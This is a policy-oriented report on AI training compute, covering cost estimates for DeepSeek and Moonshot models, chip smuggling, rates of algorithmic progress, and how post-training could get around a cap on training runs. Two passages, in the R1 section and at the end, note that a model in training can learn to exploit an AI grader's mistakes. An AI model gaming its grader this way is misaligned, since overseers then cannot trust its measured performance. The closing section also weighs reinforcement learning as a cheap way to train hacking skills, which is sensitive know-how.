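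The total also leaves out the training of the R1-type reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. Using those outputs helps explain why post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours.

Moonshot's $4.6 million figure is less well sourced. It came from one unnamed source quoted by CNBC, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. News outlets disagreed on whether it referred to Kimi K2 or to K2 Thinking, the reasoning model Moonshot built on K2. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told Reddit users that it "is not an official number", as Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. Yang said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

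K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its main run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot also used H800s. At V3's utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $4.9 million. The leaked figure is a plausible estimate of the cost of K2's main run, but it leaves no money for the reinforcement learning that produced K2 Thinking.

#### How much companies spend on experiments

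MiniMax and Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their filings disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models. They also included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
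|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu started from the FLOP that each model took and allowed three months between spending and release. They converted FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

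Since the companies don't publish their utilisation or rental prices, the calculation drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times. The shares in the table are the middle of wide distributions. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Zhipu's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its filing covers only computing bought from outside providers.

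The shares also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Denain and Wu wanted to know whether followers spend less on experiments because they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Zhipu's share doesn't. There are only three companies, and one makes much of its money from video, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily come from their products or from errors in the estimates. The evidence is stronger that final runs take a minority of research spending, since this holds for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35.

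If the final training run made up between 10 and 23% of DeepSeek's total, the research programme behind V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million. Including research costs matters most in comparisons with American companies. OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 was about 900 times the published cost of V3, but its final training runs cost only about 90 times the V3 figure. Even the smaller ratio compares one DeepSeek model with a year of OpenAI's releases, including the very large GPT-4.5.

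The published figure is still useful for estimating the cost of repeating a known method, because a lab that has already done the experiments, or has read about another lab's, doesn't need to repeat them. A lab looking for a new method would have to budget for several times the cost of its final run.

### Which chips trained Kimi K3

DeepSeek said how many chips trained V3, but for Moonshot's Kimi K3, outsiders depend on leaks and accusations. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, and its sources identified the chips as H200s. The Next Web said Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster, while Reuters more cautiously called it a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but didn't deny the arrangement or say which chips it involved. The chips' location is unclear.

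A cluster of 20,000 H200s would have been large enough to train K3. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that K3's main run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At V3's utilisation, the cluster could do that in about 40 days. The paper also suggests that a final run may be a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. On that basis, the whole programme would have taken at least 200 days, which fits within the year between K2 and K3 if the cluster was used for little else.

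Moonshot probably had other chips too. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. A person familiar with the company confirmed to Bloomberg that it could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not confirm whether it bought or rented them. Renting was generally legal at the time, so the distinction matters legally, but it hardly affects a measurement of efficiency. Since a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, 10,000 of them would have more than doubled the computing that the Alibaba cluster provided.

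*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a smaller deal, based on financing documents that Bloomberg found in November 2026. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which calls itself a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

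The deal covers only 256 chips, assuming the usual eight per server, which is too few to change any estimate of K3's compute. But the rent is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is roughly 350% above the American rate. A calculation at $2 an hour could therefore greatly understate what a Chinese lab pays for its newest chips.

Two weeks before the new American rule on remote access took effect, Moonshot was also reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

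### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't identify the chips DeepSeek used to train the model. Other accounts conflict. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for some of the training, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*. American officials say DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

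Huawei and the American officials could both be right, because DeepSeek may have used Nvidia chips for the main run and Huawei chips for post-training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham explain that post-training suits Huawei's chips better than the main run does, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, the same kind of work as answering users. They estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in inference but eight to ten in large-scale training. In the leaked investor transcript, Liang reportedly put DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think these could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but they find no proof that the main run used Huawei hardware.

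A separate group that includes Huawei has since post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The group's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), is good evidence that Ascend chips can post-train the model, but it is not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used.

The size of the main run doesn't settle the matter either. V4-Pro's main run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilisation could perform in a month if nothing broke down. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, which needed about as much compute, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. But Liang was speaking in July, three months after V4's release, and mentioned Huawei's newer 950 series, which DeepSeek may not have had in time.

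### How missing chips inflate efficiency

An estimate of Chinese compute that adds up legal imports and Huawei's production would include the Ascend chips but miss any smuggled Blackwells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to count what such estimates miss. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, based on two calculations. The first starts from indictments and news reports of chips that left legal supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases, the indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and reports of chips missing from data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raises the total to about 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the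 volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about things nobody has observed. Epoch AI's median guess is that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diversion. Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smuggling in 2024 alone came to about 140,000 chips, or between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year. Trade records also suggest a large flow. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

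Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are even harder to count. *Diversion and resale* leaves them out, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing unless it requires cloud providers to identify their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* narrows the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a limit on what might be available to rent and is a poor guide to actual use.

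Leaving these chips out makes Chinese labs look more efficient than they are. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and an analyst missed the 660,000 smuggled ones, the analyst would count 1.34 million. A lab that appeared three times as efficient as its American rivals would really be twice as efficient:

3 × (1.34 million counted ÷ 2 million used) ≈ 2

In this example, the overstatement is a factor of 1.5, with a range of 1.2 to 2.2 across Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling. If 670,000 rented chips were also missed, the central figure would rise to 2.

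Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its figures on chip ownership only on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so calculations that used earlier versions understated China's stock. Correcting by a factor of 1.5 would reduce the efficiency advantage calculated earlier with CAISI's capability lag from 1.4 to 3.2 down to 0.9 to 2.1. The right correction for that estimate is probably smaller, because Azhar and Petrovic already include some data centres abroad. National averages may also be wrong for a particular lab, because many smuggled chips pass through small dealers and the leading labs could have received much more or less than their share.

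Compute estimates for individual models avoid this problem if they are calculated from parameters and tokens. Smuggled chips could have let DeepSeek finish V3 sooner, but the run would still have taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the released weights, but the number of tokens comes only from DeepSeek. If the true number were twice as high, V3 would be half as efficient as it seems.

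Developers are not becoming more open about such details. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases of downloadable models on 24 kinds of information about their main training. Only two met the standard for reporting the compute of the final run. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 5, then 4, then 3 over successive releases. DeepSeek did publish V4's token count, but Moonshot hasn't published K3's, so the estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for K3 assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat. If Moonshot used 50 trillion, K3 took over 40% more compute than estimated.

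## Whether efficiency gains favour the side with fewer chips

Even if outsiders knew exactly how efficient each lab was, they would still need to know who else could use its methods. An efficiency gain makes up for missing chips only while the side with more chips lacks it. The size of the American lead depends on both:

American lead = (American FLOP × American efficiency) ÷ (Chinese FLOP × Chinese efficiency)

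If American labs have eight times the compute and both sides are equally efficient, the American lead in effective compute is eightfold. Suppose a new method cuts the FLOP needed by a factor of 2.5, the gain Moonshot reports for Kimi K3 over K2. The lead falls to 3.2-fold if only Chinese labs use it, grows to 20-fold if only American labs use it, and stays eightfold if both do.

Epoch AI considered how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up, and whether each approach would help them more than it helps the leaders. It thinks distillation does, but doubts that inventing methods faster or copying them does.

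The leading labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI therefore thinks the labs with more compute are more likely to find new methods first.

Labs can copy each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth as much compute as o1. But even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Leading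 labs can also copy the labs behind them, especially those that publish their research.

These reasons for doubt rest on a few cases, and there is evidence that labs don't share all their gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while efficiency differed between developers by up to a factor of 61. So one side can be much more efficient than the other, but these figures don't imply that it must be the side with fewer chips.

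### Savings that grow with the size of the run

A method that both sides use can still widen the gap if it saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguished such methods from those that help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) then estimated how much each kind had contributed to past progress.

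They trained small language models of three designs on the same web text. The first was an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. The second was a modern transformer, and the third was a transformer without four improvements that researchers made after 2017. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. As training compute grew, each design's loss fell along a curve of this form:

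loss − 1.9 = A ÷ FLOP^α

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants for each design, and a larger α means extra compute helps more. The modern transformer had an α of 0.093, the older transformer 0.089 and the LSTM 0.067. The four later improvements therefore raised α only slightly compared with the change from LSTM to transformer. In the experiments, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The exponents imply that this advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

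The other change that mattered more in larger runs was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. Under a rule from 2020, developers used most of any extra compute to make models larger. The Chinchilla rule of 2022, named after a DeepMind model, increases parameters and tokens about equally. The two rules give similar results in fairly small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this difference from published formulas and extended all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

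| Change | Reduction in FLOP needed at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Older rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | Treated as constant |

Together these changes cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

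The total is very uncertain because the LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total in every such check. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the study leaves out post-training and relies on other researchers' estimates for data.

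The exponents also show how a shared method can favour the larger lab. If one lab has eight times another's compute and both train LSTMs, the smaller lab's avoidable loss is 15% higher than the larger lab's. If both switch to transformers, both improve, but the gap grows to 21%.

### Whether today's savings are of the same kind

These results explain little of the current gap between Chinese and American labs. Labs in both countries have for years used the transformer, which Google published in 2017, and known about the Chinchilla rule, so these advances can't explain why one lab needs fewer FLOP than another today. The differences are more likely to come from mixture-of-experts designs, optimisers, data and reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues count most of these in the small 2.6-fold remainder or leave them out.

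Some of these newer savings may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that found the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely: one found a sevenfold gain over dense models at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning may behave similarly, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from its successes. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence.

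Better data may help smaller training runs more than larger ones. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* described an experiment that combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the experimenters suspect that filtering out poor text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from it. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A saving that shrinks as runs grow would favour the side with fewer chips even if both sides had it.

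But leading Chinese labs train large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run took over 700 times as much compute as the typical 2023 model in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, and about a million times as much as the largest run in the data experiment. A Chinese lab training at 10²⁵ FLOP should already get most of the benefit of a scale-dependent method. If its American rival used ten times as much compute, and the method's benefit grew with scale as strongly as the transformer's did, the rival's saving would be about 2.4 times larger. That would be a real disadvantage for the Chinese lab, but far smaller than the difference between a university's experiments and a frontier run.

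### How fast methods improve

How long a follower must wait for the leader's abilities to come within reach depends on how quickly the FLOP needed for a given capability fall. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this from 179 models, using the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to put them on one scale. They modelled capability as:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

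Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b then rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly reduction in the FLOP needed of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain (95% interval 1 to 10), while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain (7 to 50). The model also assumes that gains don't depend on scale, which was not tested for lack of data.

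Other estimates are further apart. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the models that reached each capability level with less compute than any before them. The title's figure is a weighted average across levels, while the median is 16-fold. Epoch AI reviewed these and earlier studies, including a 2024 estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, and its best guess is tenfold a year with post-training included. It acknowledges that this looks suspicious, because it implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different. It attributes much of the gain to better data and to scaling up a few older ideas. Policy documents also give wide ranges, from two- to sixfold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and from three- to 60-fold in *The Closing Window* (2026),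 a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI.

The last column of the table shows how long a country with an eighth of the leader's compute would have to wait to train an equally capable model, if both countries used the same methods and neither added chips:

waiting time in years = log 8 ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small experiments | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 55 months |
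| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 34 months |
| 2024 estimate cited by Epoch AI, pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 23 months |
| Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 14 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess with post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 11 months |
| MIRI, median for catching up | 16 | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

The ranges are not all of the same kind, and MIRI's is for its overall guess of 20-fold. The estimates also measure different things. The small experiments miss post-training and any method that only helps at scale, so their estimates are probably too low for frontier labs. MIRI's figure includes whatever helps a latecomer, such as distillation and training for known benchmarks, so it fits a follower better than a leader. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points to a far lower number, about 9% a year, for the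 scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' total. That number excludes the transformer, which saves some compute even in small runs, so it understates what developers could gain with a fixed amount of compute.

The apparent Chinese advantage also shrinks if American methods improve faster. The earlier estimate of 1.4 to 3.2, based on an eight-month lag, assumed that they improve three- to fivefold a year. The estimate falls to 1.2 to 2.0 if they improve sixfold a year, and to 0.9 to 1.4 if they improve tenfold. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, Chinese labs may simply be using methods as good as the Americans', a few months after the Americans reached the same capability.

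### Reaching a threshold and keeping a lead

Whether both sides get an efficiency gain matters much less for reaching a fixed danger threshold than for the race to the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency: an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where every developer gets more performance from the same budget. The paper measures efficiency per dollar, so cheaper chips count too, but the same reasoning applies per FLOP.

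Suppose a dangerous capability takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The largest possible training run is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10²⁵ in China. Neither country adds chips, and both use methods that become four times as efficient each year.

| Months from now | FLOP needed | American run | Chinese run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10²⁶ | Half of what is needed | One sixteenth |
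| 6 | 4 × 10²⁶ | Just enough | One eighth |
| 12 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Twice what is needed | One quarter |
| 24 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Eight times what is needed | Just enough |

China reaches the threshold 18 months after the United States, which by then can train something much more capable. If Chinese researchers find an extra method that halves the FLOP needed, China reaches the threshold in 18 months instead of 24, whether or not American labs copy the method. If they copy it, the United States can start at once and keeps its eightfold lead in effective compute; otherwise the lead falls to fourfold. Negotiators who want to keep every country below the threshold therefore can't ignore a Chinese efficiency gain just because American labs will soon have it too.

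An American lead may still help after China crosses the threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could use its better models to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

The lead from having more compute may shrink if performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute gains a developer almost nothing on that task. MIT IDE (2026), a research initiative on the digital economy, argues more generally that diminishing returns will let models trained on modest budgets approach the best ones. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models the same kind of convergence, assumes that efficiency gains reach every developer. It acknowledges that followers would catch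 up more slowly if the leaders kept their best methods secret.

### Who can read whose methods

American labs keep many of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and training methods in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Most Chinese labs release their weights and explain much of their engineering. In *Two Loops*, a 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs in open models, although it did not invent them. These designs are now standard in frontier models. Companies outside China also build on Chinese labs' weights. According to Sequoia Capital, Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new fine-tuned and adapted open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

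On its own, this one-way flow favours the side with more chips. American labs can adopt a published Chinese method and combine it with their own unpublished ones, while Chinese labs must rediscover what the Americans know. The size of a lead from new methods depends on how long the other side takes to get them:

lasting advantage ≈ yearly gain ^ (delay in years)

If Moonshot's methods improve 2.5-fold a year, its efficiency advantage is about 1.6-fold if American labs adopt them after six months and 2.5-fold if they take a full year. If American methods improve three- to fivefold a year and Chinese labs take six months to match them, the American advantage is 1.7- to 2.2-fold. These estimates are probably too high, because labs often find similar methods independently. But they show that a Chinese lab that publishes its methods must keep finding new ones to stay ahead, because its rivals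 will catch up with each one.

Publishing also helps Chinese labs because it spares them from repeating one another's experiments. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which studies innovation competitions, predicts that participants improve on records faster when they can see the leading solution. American labs also benefit from seeing published Chinese solutions, but the benefit matters more to labs that can run fewer experiments.

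American methods also reach China despite the labs' secrecy. A released product shows that an approach works, employees change companies, and Chinese labs can train on American models' answers. Some American companies still publish, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Nvidia's method for compressing the data sent to experts. Chinese labs are open about their methods, but Moonshot keeps its training data private, and that data may matter more than its model design if the Dwarkesh experiment's result applies more widely. American labs keep their datasets private too, so differences in data could favour either side.

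The fairly steady capability lag suggests that secrecy has not given American labs a growing advantage. Either much American knowledge still reaches China, or Chinese labs invent methods fast enough to compensate. Chinese labs may publish less in future, since Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases. If other Chinese labs followed, American labs would take longer to copy their methods, and foreign inspectors would find it harder to estimate how much compute a Chinese lab needs.

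## Cheap post-training and inference as routes around a training cap

A cap on the size of training runs limits the models that developers can build from scratch, but they can still improve the models they already have with further training or by letting them reason for longer. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro before a cap took effect would have a model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP. Further training with just 1% of that compute might make the model much better at a particular kind of task. Negotiators therefore need to know how much capability these methods add and how many chips they require.

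### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, which had been through the main training run but no post-training. Simple rules set the reward. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the known answers, and ran its code for programming problems against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to grade these tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes and retraining the grader takes compute.

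PPO, the older standard method, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops this network. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

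Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. In a test on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore saving memory, computing and tuning.

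R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of long reasoning to imitate. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples.

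| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The V3 scores are for the released model, which had already learned from the outputs of an R1-type model, so the gain over the base model was larger. The biggest improvements came where a program could check answers quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and the score there rose by only seven points.

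R1 also depended heavily on the expensive run that trained its base model, V3. V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### What the published costs cover

DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 H800-hours at $2 each. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, running on 512 chips for a little over eight days. R1 took another 41,000 on the same chips, and generating the fine-tuning data took the remaining 5,000. The total excludes V3, which cost 19 times as much, and earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model.

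Comparing these hours with a cap measured in FLOP means converting them to FLOP, and the result depends on the chips' utilisation. Utilisation is low in reinforcement learning because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

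DeepSeek's settings provide a rough check on how much of the chips' peak speed the training used. If every R1-Zero attempt had reached the maximum length, the model would have generated 210 billion tokens. Each token takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter: two to generate it, two to compare the result with an earlier copy of the model, and six to train on it. That comes to 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 22% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. Most attempts were far shorter, so 10% of peak is a reasonable guess and may be too high. At 10%, all of R1's post-training would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of V3's main run.

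MiniMax reported a similar cost for its reasoning model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). It rented 512 H800s for three weeks for $534,700, or about $2.07 per chip-hour. At 10% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 9 × 10²² FLOP. MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, so M1 needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens.

MiniMax also changed the learning rule. Earlier methods ignored any token whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote it. These were often rare but important words, such as "however" and "wait", that appear where the model reconsiders its reasoning. MiniMax's rule keeps every token but limits how much each one counts. In a test on a Qwen model, it matched an earlier method in half the training steps.

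M1's published cost covers only the reinforcement learning. MiniMax first trained one of its existing models on another 7.5 trillion tokens, mostly science, code, books and reasoning. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 20 times as much as the reinforcement learning. It would have cost about $3.4 million at V3's utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. A cap that exempted "post-training" without defining it could let a developer do this much additional training on an old model.

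### Reinforcement learning since R1

Post-training has grown quickly from a very small base. According to figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's post-training took 0.2% as many chip-hours as its main run. R1's took 5.5% as many. Labs have since moved from questions with short answers to long tasks in which the model writes and runs software in a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes can't damage anything else.

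Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes to train Kimi K3, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If each one hosted a single attempt, K3 made nearly ten times as many attempts as R1-Zero. Kuaishou and DeepSeek have built similar sandbox systems. Kuaishou's runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's.

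The number of sandboxes allows a rough estimate of K3's reinforcement learning compute. Suppose an attempt averaged between 20,000 and 200,000 tokens, and each token took 8 FLOP per active parameter to generate and learn from. With 104 billion active parameters, the total is:

51 million × (20,000 to 200,000) × 8 × 104 billion ≈ 0.85 to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That would be 4 to 35% of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated earlier for K3's main run. The share of chip time would be larger because of the low utilisation. At 10% utilisation, the reinforcement learning would have taken 2.4 to 24 million H100-hours, compared with about 20 million for the main run at V3's utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would have cost $5 million to $48 million. The token counts are guesses, but even the low end is 16 times R1's FLOP. Reinforcement learning for a leading model is no longer cheap, although using it to add one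 skill to a finished model may still be.

Returns to post-training also seem to diminish. *DeepSearch* (2025) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer brought marginal gains for exponentially more compute. A better way of searching for solutions during training made learning more efficient, so the limit depended partly on the method. According to Neurohive, Moonshot thought that open models were approaching a ceiling because developers kept improving reinforcement learning while model size stayed at about a trillion parameters. This was one of Moonshot's reasons for making K3 larger. If Moonshot is right, a cap on main training runs would eventually limit post-training too. But the ceiling depends on how good the best available model is when the cap begins, and K3's weights are already public.

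### What 10²³ FLOP would buy

Suppose a country holds a copy of V4-Pro from before a cap and spends 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation:

10²³ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.10 × 3,600) ≈ 280,000 H100-hours

This would take 512 H100s 23 days and cost about $560,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If utilisation were 1%, the same chips would need nearly eight months, or China could finish in 23 days with 5,120 of them. 5,120 chips would be only about 0.25% of the central estimate for China's chip stock at the end of 2025.

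The budget is nearly twice what R1's post-training took, but only 1% of V4-Pro's main run. It would cover about 5 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, a tenth of the number of sandboxes Moonshot used for K3. The country probably couldn't make V4-Pro better at everything with that many attempts, but it might get much further by spending them all on one skill.

Training that skill with reinforcement learning would need a reliable automatic test. Hacking is well suited to this because a program can check whether an attack gained access to a practice computer. Checking whether a new pathogen would spread is harder to automate because it requires laboratory work. DeepSeek found that a model-based grader becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and used one only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

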